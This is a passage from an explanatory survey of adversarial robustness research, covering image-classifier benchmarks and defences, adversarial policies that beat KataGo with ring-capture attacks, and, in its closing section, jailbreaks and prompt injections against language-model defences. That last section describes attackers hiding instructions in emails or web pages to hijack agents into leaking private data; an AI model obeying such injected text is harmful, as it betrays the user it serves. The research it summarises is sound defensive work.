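Adversarial training can work better when combined with more varied training images. PixMix blends training images with intricate patterns such as fractals. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix to L-infinity adversarial training at 4/255 raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

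### Whether people still recognise the images

A large distortion may change what an image shows, so the model's answer might be reasonable. For the 2019 version, the researchers looked at the distorted images and chose the widest range of sizes at which they could still recognise the content. Dividing by ATA also limits the influence of nearly impossible sizes. At the largest JPEG size, for example, even a network trained on the attack is only 1.1% accurate, so that size adds almost nothing to the denominator.

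For the 2023 version, Kaufmann and colleagues ran a study in which four people rated each image. Each rater chose a label from a list or marked the image as too corrupted to tell. The researchers used the majority answer.

| Images | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Average of the eight attacks | 91.2% | 4.5% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% |
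| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% |

The objection is strong only for Glitch, which greys out the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar. On the other seven attacks, people were right at least 90% of the time, far more often than any of the models. Leaving Glitch out would not change the order of the five models in the UA2 table.

The comparison with models is rough because choosing from a short list is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes. The study also covers only medium distortion. OpenAI notes that stronger defences lead attacks to distort images more, even at a fixed budget, so people might do worse on images made against a better-defended model.

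### Perceptual adversarial training

If developers cannot know which distortion an attacker will use, they could try to train against every change that a person would not notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a way to approximate this. They measure the difference between two images with LPIPS, a distance based on the internal signals of a neural network:

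d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

φ(x) collects the signals from every layer when the network processes x, rescaled so that no layer dominates because of its size. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is then ordinary adversarial training with a limit on this distance instead of an L-infinity or L2 limit.

To find an attacked image x′ within a limit of ε, the attack maximises a loss with a penalty for exceeding that limit:

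L(θ, x′, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The full version of the attack, LPA, searches for a suitable λ and then returns the image to the permitted range. Training uses a faster version that skips both steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS distance against human judgement. Participants saw an original and an attacked image for one second each and said whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

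They then tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100. PAT used none of the five attacks listed individually below. "All five" is the share of images on which all five attacks fail.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
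| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT's advantage comes from much better results on warping and recolouring. It still did worse on each attack than a network trained on that attack alone, which kept 65.3% accuracy under warping and 69.3% under recolouring. On CIFAR-10, the best version of PAT kept 27.8% accuracy against the union of four attacks. A network trained on all four kept 21.4%, but its accuracy on clean images was higher, at 84.0% against 71.6% for PAT.

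The last column shows a serious limitation of PAT. LPA searches for the kind of change that PAT was meant to cover, and it succeeded on nearly every image. PAT therefore gives useful protection against several attacks it was not trained on, but little against an attacker who searches the whole perceptual range.

PAT's lead was also small on ImageNet-UA. Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 26.2% for PAT on ImageNet-100, against 25.0% for the best L2-trained network in their full results (their main text gives 22.6%). Adding a penalty on how much the model's outputs vary between attacked versions of the same image raised PAT's score to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. One likely reason PAT's lead was small is that people easily notice snow, wood rings and polygons, so these distortions lie outside the range it trains on. *Position* (2024), a paper on defending against future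 attacks, similarly criticizes the field for concentrating on changes that people cannot see. It suggests using generative models to produce realistic visible changes for training.

### The trade-off between kinds of change

One alternative is to train on more kinds of distortion, but protection against one kind can conflict with protection against another. Tramèr and Boneh proved such a conflict between L-infinity and L1 changes in their toy problem, and a similar one between L-infinity noise and small rotations or shifts.

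Suppose the input's features form a grid like an image, with one strong feature among many weak ones. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier can ignore all those positions and rely on the weak features elsewhere, but faint noise across the whole grid then defeats it. If it relies on the strong feature, a shift can hide that feature among the weak ones. With N possible positions, the classifier's error averaged over the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N, so when N is large it can do little better than guess.

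On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on whichever attack was most damaging for each image. A network trained this way on L-infinity and L1 attacks kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose either one. Without a trade-off, it could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy of a network trained only on L1 when tested on L1 attacks. When the attacker could choose either attack, the network trained only on L1 kept 53.1%, and one trained only on L-infinity kept 16.4%. Training on both attacks therefore gained only 8 points over training on L1 alone, and it took more computation as the number of attacks grew.

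A similar network, trained on L-infinity noise and rotations, was 65.7% accurate when the attacker could use either, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker combined weaker versions of both. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues later proved in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) that, in a simple setting, no linear classifier exceeds trivial accuracy against such combinations.

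Training on one kind of change can also mask the gradients for another. MNIST images are mostly black, and Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained on L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3 had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. An L1 or L2 attack can fool the network by pushing a few black pixels above that threshold. But the gradient for a black pixel is zero until it crosses the threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow at the start. A good score on a benchmark of unfamiliar gradient-based attacks could therefore come from masking, even if the model showed none on its training attack.

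More recent work finds the same conflict across many more distortions. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) took a CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity attacks, trained it further on one attack after another for three passes through the data each, and recorded how accuracy changed under every attack. Training on L-infinity, L2 or L1 attacks improved robustness to most of the other distortions. But training on most of those distortions reduced robustness to the three norm attacks, and together, the accuracy changes from all the training added up to a net loss.

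Their own method avoids long runs on a single attack by choosing an attack at each training step, favouring those that have recently improved overall robustness while still trying the rest. The 21 attacks include all eight from ImageNet-UA's test, and training on them would break the benchmark's rule, so their results concern known attacks.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, consider a developer who updates a model whenever someone discovers a new attack. Simple retraining on the new attack weakens protection against the old ones. They proved that, with high probability, the difference between a model's average losses under two attacks is at most:

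M · average over x of [ D₁(x) + D₂(x) ] + a sampling error

D₁(x) and D₂(x) are the furthest each attack can move the model's outputs for image x, measured before the model converts them to probabilities. M reflects how quickly the loss changes with the outputs. The result suggests adding a penalty on D₁ or D₂ during training. Across L2, warping and recolouring attacks, the penalty raised accuracy against the worst of the three by 5.48 points. When an attack is still unknown, the developer can reduce only the term for the known attack, so the bound may still be large. Dai and colleagues note that existing defences against unforeseen attacks are not highly robust across attacks.

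Even attacks under the three standard norms remain difficult to defend against when the attacker can choose among them. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and selects among them for each input. It reports 39.65% accuracy against the union of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks on ImageNet-100 and 18.23% on CIFAR-100. In the same tests, MSD, a training method from 2019, reached 35.84% and 15.21%.

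## MultiRobustBench and the effect of attack strength

The main ImageNet-UA score tests each distortion at a single strength. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. Some models did well on average, but every one did worse than random guessing under its worst attack.

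The nine kinds of attack are L1, L2 and L-infinity noise, two JPEG attacks, elastic warping, a finer warping that shifts pixels individually, recolouring, and the perceptual attack. The strengths rise in equal steps. L-infinity attacks go up to 0.1 (about 25/255), about three times the usual reference budget, and L2 attacks go up to 2.5, about five times the usual budget.

The benchmark excludes the same kinds of models as RobustBench because its attacks rely on gradients. The tests under the three norms used only two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks and left out Square Attack to save time, so the true scores may be lower.

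### A game with unknown attacks

Dai and colleagues describe the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker:

1. The rules fix a set K of attacks that may occur, and a set K_learner of attacks that the defender knows about.
2. The defender trains a model h, using information about the known attacks only.
3. The defender wins if err(h; K) / min err(h*; K) ≤ γ, and otherwise the attacker wins.

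Here err is the model's error over all the attacks in K, the minimum is the error of the best possible model, and γ is a tolerance fixed in advance. The defender therefore only has to come close to the best possible model's error, not be perfect.

A defender may know all, part or none of K. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for images, because attackers can use new attacks as well as published ones. In the benchmark, the attacks used in training cover at most 21 of 181 settings (the 180 attacks, plus no attack).

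### The competitiveness ratio

Like the UAR score in the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, the competitiveness ratio (CR) allows for some attacks being harder than others. It divides a model's accuracy under each attack P by the best accuracy achievable under that attack, written acc*(P):

CR average = 100 × average over P in K of [ acc(h, P) / acc*(P) ]

CR worst = 100 × minimum over P in K of [ acc(h, P) / acc*(P) ]

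Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy against each attack, so the benchmark instead uses the accuracy of a small ResNet-18 network trained on exactly that attack. A larger or better-trained model can exceed this accuracy and score above 100 on the attack.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Attack | Specialist's accuracy | Model A | Model A's ratio | Model B | Model B's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
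| L-infinity | 50% | 45% | 90 | 20% | 40 |
| L2 | 75% | 60% | 80 | 30% | 40 |
| Elastic | 40% | 4% | 10 | 16% | 40 |

Model A has an average CR of 60 and a worst-case CR of 10. Model B scores 40 on both. Model A is the better choice if attacks arrive at random, and Model B if an attacker can pick the elastic attack every time.

### The stability constant

A model trained on L2 changes of up to 0.50 should not collapse at 0.51. The stability constant (SC) measures how sharply accuracy can change between attacks of similar difficulty:

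SC = max of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

P₁ is an attack the defender knew, P₂ is any other attack in K, and s is an attack's difficulty, measured as the specialist's error. The maximum covers only pairs whose difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points. A lower SC is better.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the specialists' errors are 30% on a known L2 attack and 32% on an unknown recolouring attack. A model with 70% accuracy on the first and 40% on the second has a ratio of 30 / 2 = 15, which is the difference in its accuracy divided by the difference in the specialists' errors. If the model's accuracy is 5% on an elastic attack with a specialist error of 45%, that result doesn't count, because the elastic attack is too much harder.

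The published constants are far larger, from about 458 to 5,823 for the models with adversarial training. A value of 4,947 would arise if accuracy differed by 49.47 points between two attacks whose difficulties differed by 0.01 points. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, 0.01 points is a single image, which is well within the variation between training runs. The size of the constant therefore depends heavily on which attacks have nearly equal difficulty. The constants can also be compared only between models trained on the same set of attacks, since P₁ comes from that set.

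### Average and worst-case results

The top three models on each leaderboard were:

| Leaderboard | Training | Clean accuracy | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, with extra data | 88.9% | 67.76 |
| Average | L2 attacks, with a million synthetic images | 91.8% | 65.44 |
| Average | L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks | 81.5% | 63.54 |
| Worst case | Perceptual attacks, with a penalty on varying outputs | 72.5% | 3.30 |
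| Worst case | Perceptual attacks | 71.6% | 3.04 |
| Worst case | No attacks, only penalties that smooth the network | 72.1% | 2.47 |

The 3.30 is the ratio of the model's accuracy to a specialist's, expressed as a percentage, although *Position* cites it as 3.3% robustness. Since no specialist is more than 100% accurate, the model's accuracy under that attack is at most 3.3%. Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10%. A model that gave every image the same label would have a worst-case CR of at least 10, which would put it first on the leaderboard.

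The two warping attacks were generally the hardest to withstand. The best score on elastic attacks alone, averaged over strengths, was 38.48, and the best on the finer warping was 50.35. None of the top three on average CR achieved either score.

### Model size, training length and extra data

To separate the effects of design choices, Dai and colleagues trained their own networks, mostly with three runs per setting. They used weaker norm attacks for these tests, so the scores can't be compared with those on the leaderboard.

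Larger networks usually do better against the attack used in training. But against many attacks, the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, whether training used perceptual, L-infinity or L2 attacks, or all three norms. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks used in training. After perceptual training, however, larger networks tended to have better worst-case scores on recolouring and the finer warping.

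Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. An untrained network guesses at random, so it is right about 10% of the time even under the worst attack. When networks were trained on L2 or L-infinity attacks, the worst-case score fell quickly over the first 50 passes through the data and then stayed roughly level. With perceptual training, elastic attacks caused the decline, and adding them to the training made little difference.

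A million synthetic images raised the average score for every kind of training tested. The worst-case score barely changed with perceptual or L-infinity training, fell with L2 training and rose with training on all three norms.

### Reading a curve of accuracy against strength

A robustness curve shows the share of images that a model still classifies correctly as the perturbation budget grows. Its left end is clean accuracy. The curve falls where the attack begins to succeed on more images, so a steep stretch means many images fail at about the same budget. A long flat stretch at large budgets is a warning sign that the attack is failing.

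Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, provide five such curves in the form of a table. They trained the same ResNet-18 at five L-infinity budgets and tested each version at all five with a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10:

| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
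| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Each row is one curve, and the curves cross. The network trained at 1/255 is more accurate than the one trained at 8/255 up to a test budget of 2/255, but less than half as accurate at 8/255. Testing only at 1/255 or only at 8/255 would miss, respectively, how quickly the weakly trained network fails or how much accuracy the stronger training loses against weaker attacks.

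Hou and Liu propose a single network that takes the expected attack strength as an extra input and adjusts its internal signals to match. On CIFAR-10, it came close to or beat the best of the five networks at every budget. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, a larger version scored only 21.8% at 8/255, against 39.6% for a network trained at that budget. Defenders don't know a real attack's strength in advance, so the network also has to work when the setting is wrong. Hou and Liu report that its robustness carries over to mismatched settings.

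The same problem appears when comparing different defences. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 16 models, most of them defended, against 15 attacks. Two were CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255, one with PGD adversarial training and the other with TRADES, a variant that balances clean and robust accuracy. Under an iterative gradient attack at 8/255, the TRADES network was more accurate, at 56.8% against 48.3%. It was still ahead at a budget of 0.05, but behind at 0.15. This reversal matters less than the crossings in the table above, because 0.15 is almost five times the budget used to train both networks.

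Scionis and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. On ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking as the L-infinity budget varied, though only one pair of L-infinity curves crossed beyond the standard budget. They score each model by the area under its curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that matches the best tested defence on every image. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest L-infinity score, 87.7 out of 100, scored only 25.5 under L1. This score removes the need to choose a budget, but a buyer can't tell from it whether a model is strong against small changes or large ones. Scionis and colleagues also used only gradient-based attacks, so gradient masking could inflate the scores.

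### Curves of accuracy against effort

Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries, with the perturbation budget fixed, and found that rankings could change along this curve too. They consider a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps more resistant than one whose accuracy does so after 10, though few real attackers would be limited to so few steps. The curve is more useful for checking whether accuracy has stopped falling by the end of the test.

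Even an accuracy curve that stays level as attack strength increases can mislead. One CIFAR-10 defence in the study adds random noise inthe network and averages several predictions. Its accuracy was 78.7% under SPSA with up to 20,000 queries, but a different query-based attack lowered it to 48.6%, and a gradient attack adapted to the randomness lowered it to 23.5%. The noise had made SPSA's gradient estimates unreliable, so adding more SPSA queries would have been a poor test.

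### Whether the worst case asks too much

There is good reason to report the worst case, because an attacker needs only one kind of attack to work. But a single weakness then determines the whole score, and the best models' worst-case CRs (3.30, 3.04 and 2.47) are too close to show much about which model is better. The average separates models more clearly, but it gives all 181 settings equal weight, as if the attacker chose at random.

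Another objection to the strongest settings is that they may change an image so much that its label no longer fits. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people spotted altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255, so changes of 25/255 are presumably easy to see, but people may still be able to tell what the image shows. In a study with only three people, Bartoldson and colleagues found that some images attacked at 8/255 no longer matched their labels, and larger budgets probably produce more such images. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy, as UAR does, helps, but a specialist may learn to use traces that people can't see.

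Later results show that the failures also occur at ordinary attack strengths. In their 2025 work on evolving attacks, Dai and colleagues tested networks against 12 attacks, at strengths including 0.5 for L2, 8/255 for L-infinity and the medium distortions of ImageNet-UA. "All twelve" is the share of images on which every attack fails.

| Training | Clean | Worst single attack | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
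| L2 | 91.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| L2, with noise penalty | 88.3% | 22.6% | 6.2% |
| L-infinity | 85.5% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| L-infinity, with noise penalty | 78.0% | 26.6% | 8.4% |

The noise penalty discourages the network from changing its outputs when random noise is added to an image. Without the penalty, the finer warping alone pushed both networks' accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. With it, no single attack pushed accuracy that low, but an attacker who could choose a different attack for each image still succeeded more than 90% of the time. MultiRobustBench's worst case is milder than this image-by-image choice because it applies one attack to all images.

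### Updating a defence as new attacks appear

*Position* concludes that a single fixed model is unlikely to withstand every future attack, and that developers should plan to update it. One version of this goal, continual adaptive robustness, sets two limits on a model's error:

- error ≤ δ_unknown during a grace period Δt after a new attack appears
- error ≤ δ_known at all other times, where δ_known is the smaller limit

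This version assumes the developer learns how each new attack works. In a harder version, called adversarial resilience, the developer sees only the altered inputs that attackers have already sent.

Continual robust training, the updating method that Dai and colleagues studied, is designed for the easier version. They tested it on CIFAR-10 by training a model against L2 attacks, then briefly training it further as they added warping, L-infinity and recolouring attacks in turn.

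Training on the newest attack alone caused heavy forgetting. Updating the network on warping lowered its accuracy under L2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty on how far an attack can move the model's outputs, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. The penalty also helped before the update, when warping was still unknown. The initial network had 48.2% accuracy under warping with the penalty and 2.1% without it.

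After all four attacks, the results depended heavily on the method of updating:

| Attacks used in each update | Accuracy against all four | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| Newest only, with penalty | 19.2% | 4.2 |
| One known attack per batch | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 34.9% | 3.4 |
| Most damaging known attack for each image | 36.0% | 8.5 |

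Training from scratch on the most damaging of the four attacks for each image reached 37.4% but took 61 hours. The version with one attack per batch and the penalty took 27 hours, 17 of them before the first update. A developer could therefore respond to a new attack in about three hours with a loss of 2.5 points. On two other image collections, training from scratch had a clearer advantage.

Even the best of these networks failed on more than 60% of images when the attacker could choose among four attacks that the developer knew. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) presents a method that directs inputs to specialised parts of a network, but still describes forgetting as an obstacle to lasting robustness.

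Progress against several known attacks at once has also been slow. *Robust CurveMoE* beat the strongest earlier method in its tests by only 2.1 to 2.4 points. *S2O* (2026), a training method based on statistics of the network's weights, reports record accuracy against the union of the three norms at two sets of budgets. On leading RobustBench models, *Auto-ART* measured a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case accuracy across several kinds of attack.

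## Defended Go programs against newly trained opponents

Researchers in the image studies updated their defences against attacks from a fixed list. In the board game Go, researchers instead trained new opponents to beat a program after each patch. The patches stopped the known opponents, but new ones kept winning, usually with a variant of the same trick.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It also searches through possible continuations before each move. Its search budget is measured in visits, which are roughly the positions it examines per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo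 is much stronger than the best human players.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to beat one particular program. Their target was KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights or gradients.

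The adversary also searches ahead. From position x, its search follows the move to whichever position c has the highest value of:

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions explored from c onwards, π(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives the move, and S is the number of positions explored from a given point. The second term favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried, and α sets its weight. An ordinary search picks the opponent's replies by the same rule, applied from the opponent's side. The adversary's search instead draws the replies from KataGo's network, so it can find moves that are bad against a good player but work against KataGo.

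An untrained adversary would lose almost every game against the full program, so it started against early versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved on to stronger versions, then to versions that used more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, since a game ends when both players pass. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the protected program, and the new adversary found a weakness that was much harder to fix.

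### Rings of stones

The second adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it by filling the last empty points next to it, which decides the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

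This "cyclic" adversary used 600 visits per move. Against the protected KataGo, it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Against KataGo without the passing rule, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each.

Amateurs beat the adversary easily, so it does not win by playing Go well. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games, then used that strategy without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

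### The three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of protecting a Go program.

The first defense was training on known attack positions, which KataGo's creator, David Wu, had already begun. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games started from positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent, and in February 2024 Wu added positions from two newer attacks.

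For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, they trained KataGo by having it play 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary further to beat the updated KataGo.

The third defence was a different network architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

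The table shows how each defence did against old and newly trained opponents. Total training includes the training of the earlier adversary that each opponent started from. The May 2023 results come from Wang and colleagues.

| Defended program | Opponent | Defender's visits | Opponent's win rate | New training (GPU-days) | Total training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original cyclic | 32 | 0% | None | 2,223 |
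| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 | 3,378 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 1,697 | 1,861 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 | 4,476 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same as previous row | 4,096 | 3% | None | 4,476 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 293 | 3,671 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from round eight | 300 | About 3% | None | 6,332 |
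| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from round nine | 4,096 | 59% | 1,005 | 7,337 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 1,237 | 1,401 |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% | None | 2,223 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 409 | 2,632 |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from capturing one back, so an adversary group that had looked dead survives. Adding positions from this attack to KataGo's training cut the attack's win rate at 512 visits from 91% to zero, with no wins in 200 games.

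Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. The May 2024 version had received 4.7 times as much as the May 2023 version, yet the adversary retrained against it won more often, with a quarter as much new training. The comparison is imperfect because the later adversary started from one that could already beat a patched KataGo. Still, these results show no sign that attacks were becoming impractical.

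In the nine-round experiment, each updated program usually beat all the earlier adversaries when given at least 16 visits. All nine adversaries attacked rings, varying the ring's size and position and the shape of the group inside. A human player who learned to stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop the rest, but KataGo's training did not generalise in this way. The defence also made the program slightly weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66% of games against the final program when both used 4,096 visits.

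Training the round-nine adversary took 26% as much computation as training the program it beat, but that program's total includes KataGo's original training. Over the nine rounds alone, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and the defences 282, so finding a new weakness took about 18 times as much computation as fixing a known one. The smaller amount of computation needed for fixes helps a defender only if someone finds the weakness before an attacker uses it, so a developer who wants to stay ahead has to run the attacks too.

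The transformer had no training against cyclic attacks, yet it lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary. A tester who ran only that adversary might have concluded that the new architecture had fixed the problem. After retraining, the adversary won 78% of games, even though the transformer used 128 times as much search. Training the adversary took nearly five times as much compute in total as training the transformer, so the attack needs little compute only for someone who already has the original adversary.

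The researchers also built a ring on a small 11-by-11 board in a position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White 1.7%. This suggests that the problem lies with rings themselves, not just with relating distant parts of a large board. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would solve it.

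### Robustness without a perturbation budget

In the image tests, a defender can object that an attack exceeded the budget or changed what the picture shows. A defender can't make either objection in Go, because the adversary makes only legal moves and the rules decide who won. KataGo ordinarily trains by playing against a copy of itself, which tries to win but has the same blind spots. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this may be why the weakness survives.

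The attacks on Go programs have no budget ε, so robustness needs other definitions. One requires that a program not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. All the defended programs fail this test because they lose to attacks that amateurs can defend against almost every time.

Another measure is the cost of training a successful attacker. For a program with a fixed search budget, robustness at level p is:

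the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins at least a share 1 − p of games, using no more search per move than the program

Nobody can try every way of training an opponent, so a successful attack within the search limit gives only an upper bound on the training compute needed. At p = 50%, the program's own training compute is already an upper bound, because a copy of the program would win half the games. A new attack can lower the bound, just as it can lower a model's measured robust accuracy.

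Testing a defended program against adversaries trained in other experiments can also reveal weaknesses. The December 2023 KataGo no longer lost to the original cyclic adversary, but at 4,096 visits it lost 36% of games to the round-nine adversary, which had never trained against it.

### Whether more search protects the program

More search at play time helps against any fixed adversary, but the size of the benefit depends on the attack. The gift attack loses most of its effectiveness beyond about 1,024 visits, because the trap takes only a few moves and a modest search can find it. Attacks that capture a ring of stones require the search to look much further ahead, because the ring can be impossible to save long before it is captured.

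Raising the defender's search from 4,096 to 65,536 visits cut the retrained cyclic adversary's win rate from 65% to 27% against the December 2023 KataGo, and from 75% to 56% against the May 2024 version. The round-nine adversary's win rate fell from 59% to 42%. The adversaries' strategies still worked against defenders that searched far more than those they had trained against, which used at most 1,024 visits.

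Two adversaries trained separately against the nine-round program won 81% and 91% of games when it used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. A tester who used only these two would have concluded that 4,096 visits made the program nearly safe, although the round-nine adversary won most of its games at that setting.

A stalled attack is only weak evidence that a program is safe. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against programs using high search. The programs from rounds five, six and eight looked unusually robust against their own adversaries, but the round-nine adversary beat them all.

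Tseng and colleagues compared the benefit of search with a baseline in which each program played a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. The defender needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its own copy. Extra search therefore helped less against these adversaries, which are otherwise weak players, than against a strong player.

Even without search, the gift adversary and the two separately trained ones won 13–29% of games against defenders using 512 visits, so searching more than the defenders does not fully explain the adversaries' wins.

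Search also increases the computation needed to train an attack. For one of the separately trained adversaries, training against a defender that used 1,024 visits instead of 256 took slightly more than four times as much computation. But the defender has to search on every move, and ten million visits can take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

A high search budget does not stop human attackers either. The team's Go expert used a large ring to beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits.

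### Later network designs

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They trained this network and a purely convolutional one on a million human games. Both then played the original cyclic adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring, with 30 games per opening. The adversary won 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

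The mixed network handles these rings clearly better, without having trained on the attack. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it. The pure transformer had done even better against the original adversary, though that test used full games. It then lost most of its games to a retrained adversary.

KataGo now has a transformer-based network. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports that it plays better and misreads complicated fights less often. This improvement does not show whether the ring weakness remains, since KataGo was already superhuman when the first cyclic adversary beat it. Go programs still struggle with circular groups, according to Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview with KataGo's creator.

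## Twelve language-model defences under adaptive attack

People who attack language models, like the Go adversaries, have no perturbation budget. They can write any text, so the threat model has to state who the attacker is and what counts as success. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to make a model produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. Injections matter most for agents, models that can act through tools, because a hijacked agent can send private data to a stranger.

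*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested twelve defences. The defences' original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

### Four groups of defence

Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material without changing the model. Spotlighting marks that material so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds a string optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests.

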